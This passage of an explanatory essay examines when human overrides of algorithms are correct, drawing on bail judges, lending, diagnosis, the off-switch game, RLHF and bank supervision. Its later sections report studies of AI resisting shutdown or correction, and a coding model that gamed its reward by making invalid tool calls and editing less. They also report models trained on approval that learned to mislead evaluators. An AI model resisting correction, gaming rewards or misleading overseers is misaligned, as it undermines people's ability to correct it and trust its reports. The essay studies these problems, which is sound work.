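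Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Stronger judges' release rates hardly changed. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the stronger ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

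Part of the stronger judges' results may come from the conditions they set rather than from better predictions. They were 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while weaker judges set cash bail more often. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, stronger judges would have lower misconduct rates even if they released the same people. Angelova and colleagues cite evidence that cash bail does not change behaviour, but this does not settle whether treatment and supervision do.

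Luck is a less likely explanation because, after adjusting for statistical noise, judges' results in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their results in the second half. But the estimates were generally too imprecise to tell whether a particular judge was better or worse than the algorithm.

Other organisations can use the method if they have many practitioners, assign cases to them more or less at random, and can measure what they are trying to achieve. They also need records of everyone who applied. The Chinese small-business lender could not use the method because it kept no records of the people it refused.

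### Why experience may not be enough

Practitioners may use a model for years without discovering whether it is better than they are. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, show mathematically that this can happen even if the practitioners have no prejudice against machines.

In their example, a doctor gets advice from a machine on whether to perform biopsies. She does not know whether its judgment is better or worse than her own. After each biopsy, she learns whether the patient had the disease and updates her opinion of the machine. If she does no biopsy, she does not find out, so her opinion stays the same.

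Suppose a doctor doesn't know whether she has a better machine, which flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, or a worse one, which flags 70% and 30%. When the machine flags a patient who turns out to be sick, she multiplies her odds that it is the better one by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3. When it flags a healthy patient, she multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third, so it takes more than four correct flags to offset one false alarm.

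Suppose the machine is the better one, 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, and the doctor follows its advice. She sees 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, and her confidence in it falls sharply. Counting the 810 healthy patients it correctly cleared would more than restore her confidence, but she never confirms that they were healthy.

Once she trusts the machine less, she starts doing biopsies on patients who seem suspicious to her even though the machine cleared them. Some turn out to be healthy, so her trust recovers and the cycle begins again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the disease is rare enough, the doctor will never settle on an answer. In this example, that means fewer than about 33% of patients are sick.

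A doctor can make the opposite mistake when the disease is common. If the machine is the worse one and 700 of 1,000 patients are sick, a doctor who follows it sees 490 correct alarms and only 90 false ones. She does not find out about the 210 sick patients it missed. With these error rates, she may come to trust the machine permanently once more than about 65% of patients are sick.

A doctor who decides which patients to biopsy before seeing the model's recommendations eventually learns who was right. Her choices don't depend on the model, so the biopsies test its negative recommendations as well as its positive ones.

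This result is theoretical, and real doctors have other evidence. For example, a patient sent home with an undetected disease may come back with worse symptoms. The argument applies most strongly where one kind of mistake stays hidden for good, as when a lender refuses someone who would have repaid. In such cases, frequent overriding does not prove algorithm aversion, because practitioners may never have seen the evidence that would persuade them to trust the model.

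The doctor in this example does not choose biopsies to learn from them, but doing so would not completely solve the problem. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) considers a person who decides optimally when to experiment. If a bad outcome is unlikely enough, this person either experiments forever and learns its true probability, or stops and overestimates it from then on. A lender who stopped lending to a group after a few early defaults might be overestimating its risk in this way. More loans might not have been worth the expected cost, but without them the lender would never discover that the group was safer than it seemed.

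### When the outcome is not the real goal

An organisation that recovered every missing outcome could still misjudge its overrides by measuring the wrong thing. Suppose a tool predicts whether a defendant will commit any kind of misconduct. One defendant has a 30% chance of missing a court date and a 1% chance of committing a violent crime. Another has a 15% chance of missing court and an 8% chance of committing a violent crime. The tool rates the first as riskier (31% against 23%, if the two events never coincide) and recommends detaining only that person.

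A judge who detains only the second defendant overrides the tool twice. These overrides raise expected misconduct, the tool's target, by 8 percentage points. But they cut the expected rate of violence from 8% to 1%, and the court may care most about violence.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that many algorithms predict something other than what their designers want. For example, a model built to automate a radiologist's work predicts the diagnoses radiologists make in the moment, although the aim is to reproduce their considered judgment. If a hospital used those quick diagnoses as its standard, a radiologist who looked again and corrected one would appear to have made a mistake.

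Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) show that existing statistical corrections for a wrong target can become unreliable when the decisions themselves affect outcomes, and propose a correction that deals with both problems.

#### Did the judges have other goals?

The law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. This makes the tool's target more defensible than most, but judges might still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others.

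When the researchers weighted each kind of outcome by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same as before. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violent crimes.

These checks make it unlikely that the judges were simply pursuing a different mix of the same goals. Weighting arrests differently does not remove the bias from where police patrol, but the result was much the same for missed court dates, which do not depend on patrols.

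Keeping one's job is another goal that the data on misconduct would not show. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. An auditor who looked only at the weeks before an election might wrongly conclude that the judges had come to agree with the tool.

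#### Finding mistakes without knowing the goals

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared the decisions of New York City judges with those of a machine-learning model. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) examines what such comparisons can establish when judges may have unknown goals and private information.

In a 2022 draft, Rambachan points out that the earlier study pooled all the judges. Its conclusions about their mistakes therefore require every judge to have the same goals and the same kind of private information, and to apply those goals equally to all defendants. No pattern of decisions can prove a mistake if any fact about a defendant might affect a judge's goals, or if detained defendants might have behaved in any way if released.

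Two assumptions make a test possible. The first is that some facts, such as a history of missed court dates, matter to the judge only as signs of risk. The second is that cases are assigned to judges almost at random, which lets researchers estimate a limit on how badly the detained defendants could have behaved if released.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants with clean records, and 10% of those released miss court. Even if everyone this judge detained would have missed court, at most 19% of the whole group would miss court if all were released (the 9% who did, plus the 10% who were detained). A stricter judge releases only half of a similar group, and 10% of those released miss court, which is 5% of the group. That leaves at most 14% of the group who were detained and would have missed court, or 28% of the people this judge detained.

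Now suppose the stricter judge also releases some defendants with long histories of missed court dates, and 40% of them miss court again. Let *τ* be the highest risk at which this judge will release someone. If the judge's beliefs about risk are accurate, then

average risk of those released ≤ *τ* ≤ average risk of those detained

Releasing the people with long histories implies that *τ* is at least 40%, while detaining the people with clean records implies that it is at most 28%. These cannot both be true. The judge's private information cannot explain the contradiction, because whatever the judge knew, the risk of the people released should have been below *τ* and the risk of the people detained above it.

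Rambachan applied tests of this kind to New York decisions from 2008 to 2013 and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes. These judges responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants.

The 20% figure does not contradict the 90% that Angelova and colleagues found, because the two studies covered different cities and measured different things. Angelova and colleagues assumed that judges had the goal the law gave them, and counted every judge who did worse than an algorithm. Rambachan counted only judges whose decisions no goal within a broad class could justify, so 20% is a minimum.

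Uncertainty about goals also affects how to correct the mistakes. Rambachan's draft scored each policy by a weighted average of the rates of missed court dates and detention, assuming the worst about the missing outcomes. Using an algorithm only for the very low-risk and very high-risk defendants whom judges misjudged was never worse than letting the judges decide every case, and was up to 20% better. Replacing those judges entirely could make results up to 25% worse, depending on the weights.

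### Three ways to check, and a cheaper substitute

Organisations can collect evidence about overrides deliberately, or they can use differences between practitioners that already exist.

| Method | Main cost | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a random sample of cases | Reviewers' time, mostly spent on sound recommendations | Errors that practitioners accepted as well as those they overrode | What would have happened under an action nobody took |
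| Ask for a blinded second opinion | Another practitioner's time | Whether someone who has not seen the recommendation reaches the same view | Mistakes that both practitioners make |
| Honour overrides at random | Harm from the worse of the two decisions | How overrides affect real outcomes on average | Anything about choices too dangerous to leave to chance |
| Compare practitioners who receive similar cases | Good records and thousands of cases | How practitioners perform as a group | Which particular overrides were right |

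#### Random audits

An audit must include accepted recommendations. In the earlier example, Lender A and Lender B had identical override records, although Lender B's model was far worse. An auditor who could reliably recognise errors would find about 1 in a random sample of 100 accepted recommendations from Lender A, and about 19 in a sample of the same size from Lender B.

Audits work better for hospital alerts than for loan refusals, because a reviewer can check an alert against the patient's chart. A reviewer looking at a refused loan might find that the model used the wrong income figure, but could not tell whether the applicant would have repaid. The lender would have to make some of these loans to find out.

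#### Blinded second opinions

A second practitioner can assess any case, including one with no outcome, without anyone having to take a risky action. The reviewer should see neither the recommendation nor the first decision. Albright found that a lenient recommendation makes judges more lenient, so a reviewer who saw the recommendation might also move towards it.

A blinded reviewer who sees only the file may also lack information the doctor had. Someone reviewing the record of the patient with a Glasgow-Blatchford score of 1 might send her home, because the record does not mention that she takes blood thinners. The hospital could ask one reviewer to judge the file alone and another to judge it with the doctor's note about the blood thinners. If only the second reviewer would admit the patient, the doctor's knowledge of the blood thinners probably explains the override.

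Neither reviewer can show that the patient would have bled. Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than an observed outcome, especially when the experts have learned to make the same mistakes. For example, all 12 experts who tested EduPanel overlooked the same error about cell division.

#### Honouring some overrides at random

The car-parts retailer used the most direct method when it honoured its buyers' vetoes in only some stores. The lender with 60 hidden outcomes could similarly toss a coin for each applicant its officers wanted to refuse against the model's advice, and so lend to about 30 of them.

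About 24 of the 30 would default if the officers had spotted bad risks, but only one or two would if the officers had refused people at random, so the results would clearly distinguish the two possibilities in the earlier table. The experiment would be expensive only if the officers were right, because if they were wrong the lender would gain about 28 good customers it would otherwise have turned away.

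More precise answers need more loans. With *n* outcomes and a true override precision of *p*, the margin of error is roughly

2 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If precision is near 50%, the lender needs about 100 outcomes to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. At 30 outcomes per 1,000 applications, this would take more than 3,000 applications. The lender could limit its losses by making the test loans smaller, but smaller loans are easier to repay, so the results might not apply to loans of the usual size.

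Practitioners may also change their behaviour if they know a coin toss could cancel their decisions. Some might stop explaining their overrides, and others might override more freely because they feel less responsible for the result.

A hospital could not reasonably send home a random half of the patients its doctors wanted to admit, and a court could not detain people at random, so both have to rely more on audits, second opinions and existing differences between practitioners. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that noisy, inconsistent human decisions are useful because they create such differences. When one judge releases the kind of defendant another would detain, the records contain something close to an experiment. If a court made all its judges follow the algorithm, nobody would see how the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining would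 have behaved if released.

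## How a learning system can tell human error from its own wrong assumptions

Audits, second opinions and experiments all depend on someone deciding to investigate an override. Some systems automatically update their estimate of what people want whenever someone overrules them. A robot arm can learn from a push, and a language model from the answers people reject.

The designers of a learning system must decide how much weight it gives each human correction. If the system treats every correction as right, it will copy people's mistakes, but if it discounts the corrections it can't explain, it may discard the best evidence that its assumptions are wrong.

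### A model of imperfect choices

Most of these systems assume that people usually choose the better action, and do so more reliably when the difference matters more. When someone can either accept or override a recommendation, the standard model is

P(override) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*β* × *D*</sup>)

*D*, the utility difference, is how much better the override is than the recommendation, given what the person wants. *β* is the person's reliability. When *β* is 0, the person is equally likely to choose either action, and when *β* is high, they almost always choose the better one.

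Suppose a system scores sending a patient home 2 points higher than admitting her, so *D* = −2, but the doctor admits her. The table shows three possible explanations.

| Explanation | *D* | *β* | Chance of an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable doctor made a rare slip | −2 | 1 | 12% |
| The doctor is unreliable | −2 | 0.1 | 45% |
| A reliable doctor knows a fact that makes admission better | +2 | 1 | 88% |

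If the system has no input for blood thinners, it cannot represent the last explanation. After several such overrides, it can only lower its estimate of *β*, which rates the doctor as careless even though the overrides were correct.

In this model, carelessness alone cannot raise the chance of overriding a better recommendation above 50%, however low *β* is. When people override one kind of recommendation most of the time, they must therefore prefer the other action, rightly or wrongly.

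Below that limit, the choices alone cannot settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any pattern of behaviour fits any set of goals, given a suitable assumption about how the person turns goals into actions. For example, three different accounts predict the doctor's behaviour perfectly: she is perfectly rational and wants what she chose, she wants the opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it, or she acts the same way whatever she wants.

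Preferring the simplest account of the doctor's behaviour does not help, because these odd accounts are among the simplest. Designers therefore have to assume something about how people make mistakes. In the standard model, mistakes are random, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human errors are often systematic. A hospital can also use evidence from outside the doctor's behaviour, such as which patients later bled, once it has agreed that bleeding is a bad outcome.

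### When a machine gains by letting people stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot built to help a person should let that person switch it off. The robot has a possible action but is uncertain how much the person would value it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

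Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the system waits for the person to decide, and the person is rational, they will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 6 points on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the action might be either good or bad.

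People sometimes make mistakes, so in this example the person judges the action correctly with probability *q*. If the robot gives the action a probability *p* (above one half) of being good, waiting beats acting only when *q* is greater than *p*. A robot that is 60% sure the action is good should wait only for someone who is right more than 60% of the time, and if it is 90% sure, that threshold rises to 90%. This is equivalent to the earlier rule about override precision, because *q* exceeds *p* exactly when more than half of the person's stops would be correct.

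For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the general result is

gain from waiting = *σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *s* measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its true value, and *c* is the chance that the person will reverse the robot's best guess. If the person presses the switch at random, *s* is zero and waiting can only lose value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has low uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler has little idea, so the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

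The result depends on how well founded the robot's confidence is. About 4% of patients with a Glasgow-Blatchford score of 0 or 1 had a bad outcome, so a system might be 96% sure that sending such a patient home is right. If wrongly sending a patient home and wrongly keeping one in hospital were equally serious, the system would ignore any doctor who was right less than 96% of the time. But the 96% is an average over all low-scoring patients, and it may be much too high for those who take blood thinners.

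Later work reaches similar conclusions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Carey's result that a robot with wrong initial beliefs about a person's values or rationality may resist correction even though its designers built it to defer. It adds that the robot may have less reason to wait if it can get the same information elsewhere. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, because bell curves and the standard choice model are usually unrealistic.

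### Following orders or inferring what people want

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses past orders to estimate what the person wants, then does whatever that estimate favours. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features. Only the person knows the weights, and their orders are sometimes mistaken.

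If the robot's model is correct and it makes the best use of the orders, it never does worse on average than the obedient robot, and it does better whenever the person makes mistakes. The robot can't fully trust any single order, but it can learn the weights from many of them, and eventually it disobeys only the mistaken ones. Its long-run advantage is largest with the least reliable people, though it takes longer to learn from them.

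A formal argument supports letting a system overrule the people who correct it, but the argument can fail if the system's model lacks a feature that people care about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked such a feature disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than an obedient robot, which benefits from the missing feature indirectly because the person considers it when giving orders.

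Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. Robots with them still did better than the obedient robot and erred towards obeying. Milli and colleagues also prove that misjudging how reliable people are, by using a wrong value of *β*, does not change the robot's actions if it uses the weights that make the past orders most likely.

They also propose a test for missing features. For nearly any single order, the robot can find some weights that would make that order the best choice. If no weights can explain an order, the robot may be missing a feature.

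Suppose a coffee machine models customers' preferences as a weighted sum of size and strength, and offers a small weak coffee, a medium one of medium strength, and a large strong one. Whatever the weights, the medium coffee can never score higher than both of the others. If many customers order it, the model must be missing something, such as which cup fits in a car.

In the simulations, the robot obeyed its first ten orders and counted how many it could explain when it considered each order separately. If the share was not close to 100%, it kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

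### A robot that detects a missing goal

Designers often fix *β* in advance. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot instead estimates *β* separately for each goal on its list. *β* is high for a goal that explains the person's actions well, so if it is low for every goal, the person probably wants something not on the list.

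The researchers tested this with a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's goals combined three features: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from the laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high *β* for the correct goal. When they tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, which was not one of the robot's features, *β* was low for every goal.

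The method failed when a known feature could stand in for the missing one. From a different starting point, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot then gave a high *β* to avoiding the laptop, so there was no sign that a goal was missing. A hospital system could make the same mistake if older patients were more likely to take blood thinners. It might attribute doctors' caution to the patients' age, and the need for another input would go undetected.

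The method also gave misleading results when people were pursuing a goal the robot could represent. To keep the cup as near the table as possible, the arm should drop straight down and then move along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which made them look unreliable, and the goal became clear only when all 12 demonstrations were combined. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people act.

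#### Learning from pushes

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. For each push, the robot calculates the least effort that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and estimates

*β* = *k* ÷ (2*λ* × (effort used − least effort needed))

where *k* is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and *λ* is how much people dislike effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table will push almost straight down, so little effort is wasted and *β* is high. Someone turning the cup upright may lower it slightly by accident. As a way of lowering the cup, this is inefficient, so *β* is low.

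Bobu and colleagues asked another 12 people to correct the arm. In some trials *β* was fixed, and in others the robot estimated it and learned less from pushes that its features could not explain. When people corrected something the robot had no feature for, estimating *β* brought the robot's behaviour closer to what they wanted, and they reported fewer unwanted changes. When the robot did have the feature, the two methods performed about equally well.

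Participants did not report that the robot understood or completed the task any better, perhaps because estimating *β* only prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson. A robot that simply discards unexplained pushes will never learn to keep the cup upright. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could instead stop and ask for clarification, so that the push helps reveal a fault in its model.

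*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that detects which features people's demonstrations have left unclear and requests new demonstrations of those features. This improved learning in simulation. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses comparisons between possible behaviours for the same purpose. Both methods clarify features the robot already represents, so they would not reveal a feature it doesn't represent.

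### Testing whether overrides form a pattern

Overrides caused by random carelessness should be spread fairly evenly among similar recommendations, while those caused by information the model lacks should cluster in the cases where that information matters. Overrides would be clustered in this way if, for example, people overrode 8 of the 20 recommendations for care-home patients but only 4 of the 80 for other patients.

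If the override rate is 12% for everyone, the probability of this exact record is

0.12<sup>12</sup> × 0.88<sup>88</sup>

If it is 40% for care-home patients and 5% for the others, the probability is

0.4<sup>8</sup> × 0.6<sup>12</sup> × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95<sup>76</sup>

The second figure is about 1,560 times the first, so the records are strong evidence for two different rates. But the ratio is somewhat exaggerated, because the 40% and 5% rates come from the same records, and two rates chosen this way always fit at least as well as one.

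Searching many groups of cases for a pattern makes it more likely that one will appear by chance. If overrides were unrelated to the kind of case, the chance that at least 8 of the 12 overrides would fall in a group of 20 cases chosen in advance is about 1 in 5,000. But a computer that tried 1,000 independent groups of that size would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one such pattern. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient, taken three at a time, already define 960 groups, although many overlap.

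Developers therefore need to set the group and the two override rates before testing them on new cases. Suppose people override 7 of the next 20 care-home recommendations and 5 of the next 80 others. The new cases alone are about 120 times as likely under the two rates as under a single rate. If people instead override 2 of the 20 and 10 of the 80, the new cases are about 2,650 times as likely under a single rate, and the original pattern was probably luck.

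A confirmed pattern does not prove that the model is wrong. With *β* = 1, the standard model predicts a 5% override rate when the recommendation is better by 2.9 points and a 40% rate when it is better by only 0.4. A system that treated the care-home patients as close calls should therefore predict more overrides for them. The pattern is evidence of a fault only if the system rated those recommendations as clearly right.

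People may also share a bias. If most judges were harsher on black defendants, or most loan officers favoured borrowers from their own province, their overrides would form as clear a pattern as a fault in the model would. New cases would show the same pattern because the bias would persist. A pattern can rule out random carelessness, but the system needs outcomes or independent judgments to tell a shared mistake from a fault in the model.

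### Disagreement in training language models

Developers face this problem on a large scale when they train language models on human preferences. Raters choose between two answers to the same question, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually relies on the standard choice formula, with *D* as the difference between the two answers' scores. Because the scores are the same for every rater, the formula treats disagreements between raters who want different things as chance.

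Some of the disagreement is chance. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer only 68.0% of the time. Ignoring ties, people would be this consistent if they picked the answer they really preferred 80% of the time in each session (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Two raters with identical tastes and the same error rate would also agree only 68% of the time, so disagreement in a third of comparisons would not show that their values differed. The sample was only 75 comparisons. People were less consistent when their preference was slight, as the standard model predicts.

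*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats most disagreement of this kind as noise that developers should remove. Its estimates of the share of noisy labels range from 1.4% in one public data set to 47.8% in another. Random labels would be wrong 50% of the time, so the higher figure would make that data set nearly useless. However, many of the supposedly noisy labels may record real preferences that the method could not explain. The paper reports that ambiguous questions draw more disagreement.

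#### Raters who want different things

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined individual disagreements in two data sets and found recurring causes. Raters differed over the right length and layout for an answer, and over whether and how the model should refuse a request. For creative requests, their choices often depended on taste. More careful rating would not remove any of these differences.

Raters may also have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers reflect stable preferences, others weak preferences that depend on how researchers ask, and others no preference at all. Asking the same person again, as in the three-day test, can help identify unstable choices, but a person with no real preference may still choose consistently out of habit.

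Developers can try to handle the different causes separately. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes labels that logically contradict each other but keeps differences of judgment. If two raters prefer the same answer, but one rates the rejected answer "normal" and the other rates it "bad", the model learns a range of possible ratings. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models to predict both the average opinion and how widely opinions vary. This keeps information that a majority vote would erase, but developers still have to choose whose preferences the final model follows. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed to respect diversity may still select a single answer.

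#### Raters against the reward model

When a rater disagrees with a reward model, either may be wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used language models and reward models to filter out doubtful comparisons. Relabelling the discarded comparisons and adding them back improved the results, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. But the paper warns that the filters are also biased and discarded some sound comparisons.

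*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives an example of such a bias. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of comparisons before training reward models. As the share rose to 50%, which leaves no information about people's preferences, the correlation between the models' scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A rater who preferred a short, correct answer would then appear to be making a mistake. The models' accuracy on comparisons showed little sign of the damage.

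#### Disagreement that reveals faulty rules

Disagreement can also reveal faults in the written rules that developers use for training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models requests in which two values conflicted. In one, a user wanted a paragraph with no caveats promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs.

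Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules. All five models failed this check on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly. If five very different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules may contradict each other. The researchers read the cases and found such contradictions.

Disagreement was useful here in the same way as a low-precision override. These failures were 4.6 times as common among disputed requests as in a random sample, though about 95% of the disputed requests showed none. The judges were three language models, including one of the five being tested, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. Some of the apparent violations may reflect how the judges read the rules, although differing readings can also be a sign that the rules are unclear.

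### Learning to avoid overrides

A system trained to attract fewer overrides can do so without making fewer errors. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft with a supervisor who stopped it if it descended too fast near the ground. One training method, which only rewarded avoiding these stops, produced a craft that had no interventions because it never approached the ground, and so it never landed.

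How well this kind of training works depends on how much the interventions reveal. If a supervisor stepped in at every action except the best one, a system could avoid interventions only by doing the task perfectly. If the supervisor steps in only to prevent one kind of accident, a great many bad strategies avoid it too. Pronovost and colleagues therefore also penalise the system for departing from an earlier policy that already had some idea of the task:

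score = −(interventions) − *ω* × (departure from the earlier policy)

where *ω* sets the strength of the penalty. This improved performance across a range of supervisors, but it relies on the earlier policy being partly right.

The bleeding patients show how the problem might arise in a hospital. The most accurate cutoff was right for 79% of patients, but doctors would have overridden at least 46% of its recommendations. If the hospital trained the system to avoid overrides, it could recommend admitting everyone. Doctors who kept admitting 86% of patients would then override only 14% of the recommendations, but just 42% of the recommendations would be right. Even if the hospital had good reason to admit more patients, the lower override rate would not show that the system had become better at identifying which patients needed admission.

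Some methods explicitly aim for a low rate of intervention. *MEReQ* (2024) tries to bring the rate below a chosen threshold with as few human interventions as possible. It also includes artificial tests in which the true goal was known, so that the learned behaviour could be checked against it. A company that trains on its customers' decisions can't make this check because it doesn't know their true goal.

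#### Coding assistants that learn from rejections

Companies already train commercial products in this way. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its code-completion model on programmers' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss, but the acceptance rate alone could not show whether the model had also become better at writing code.

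Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe two ways in which another Cursor model learned to avoid penalties. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor then began counting invalid requests as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that the model was editing less and less.

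GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a similar lesson from Copilot, its coding assistant. The company originally optimised for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It began to also measure how much of the suggested code programmers kept. An early version of the newer training led to the opposite problem, suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

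#### Errors that become harder to see

A system trained on human approval may also learn to make its errors more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training on an imperfect reward with training on whether answers were correct. The imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. Rewarding only correct answers increased accuracy, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell.

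Training on approval can reduce the share of errors that are caught, even as the override rate falls. Only a measure not used in training can reveal this.

Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that real users are harder to fool than simulated tests and that each attempt to cheat in effect becomes a bug report. That is plausible for programmers, who soon find out when code doesn't run, but less reassuring for a lender, whose staff may never learn that an applicant they refused on the model's advice would have repaid.

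## Rules for recording, reviewing and acting on overrides

Few organisations have to record overrides, let alone track their outcomes, but large banks are an exception. Banks must hold capital against loans that may go bad, and regulators let some of them calculate the amount with their own models, which grade borrowers by their probability of default. Staff who have information the model doesn't use can change a borrower's grade. A better grade usually lets the bank hold less capital, so supervisors have good reason to check these changes.

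### What bank supervisors require

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach* is the international standard for banks' credit risk models. Banks that use it must monitor cases in which staff changed a model's rating, left out a variable or altered an input. They must name the people who approve these overrides and track the performance of the overridden loans separately. The Committee accepts that models may avoid some human errors, but says they also make errors because they use only part of the available information. It therefore wants human reviewers to concentrate on a model's known weaknesses while the bank keeps trying to improve it.

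The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) sets out what it expects them to do:

- record every override, the reason for it and the rating before the change
- analyse overrides every year against numerical thresholds, and investigate if the results cross one
- compare how well the ratings separated good borrowers from bad ones before and after the overrides
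- sort overrides by root cause, to see whether one situation keeps triggering them

According to the ECB, too many overrides could be a strong sign of a weak model, because large and repeated corrections can result from misspecification. But if overrides do not consistently make ratings more accurate, the bank should restrict their number and size. A high override rate is therefore a reason to investigate whether the model or the staff need correcting.

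The hardest overrides to handle under these rules are those that make ratings less accurate on average but still occur disproportionately where the model is wrong. A bank that only compared accuracy before and after overrides would restrict them and miss faults in the model that sorting them by cause could reveal. For example, staff may improve a borrower's grade because a strong parent company supports it. If they do this often, the ECB expects the bank to consider making such support an input to the model.

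Banks should be stricter about overrides that improve a grade than about those that worsen it. This limits the temptation to raise grades to save capital, but it probably also means banks collect less evidence about borrowers whom the model underrates.

These rules cover changes to ratings but not the lending decisions that follow. If an officer lowers a borrower's grade and the bank still lends, perhaps at a higher price, the bank will see whether the borrower defaults. Selective labels are therefore less of a problem than when an officer refuses the loan. But a bank could keep a perfect record of rating overrides and still know little about how often its officers refuse applicants with good ratings.

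The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) has a blunter rule. Its *Input and Output Overrides* says that a model staff frequently and materially override is not fit for purpose, and that the bank using it must recalibrate or replace it. This treats a high override rate as proof of a bad model, so staff who disliked a good model could get rid of it by overriding it often enough.

#### What changed in 2025 and 2026

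The ECB (2025) refined its expectations for banks' internal validation in the July 2025 edition of its guide, and the June 2026 edition lists no further changes to them. A separate reform may matter more for correcting faults in models. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026), since 1 October banks have been able to start using major changes to their credit-risk models shortly after submitting a complete application. A bank that discovers a missing input through its overrides can therefore add it sooner.

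American regulators, by contrast, have dropped their specific guidance on overrides. Their 2011 guidance told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track the results. It said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, often meant the model needed revision. In April 2026 they replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not mention overrides. The new text recommends listening to the people who use a model and comparing its outputs with real outcomes, so a bank could still choose to study overrides. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

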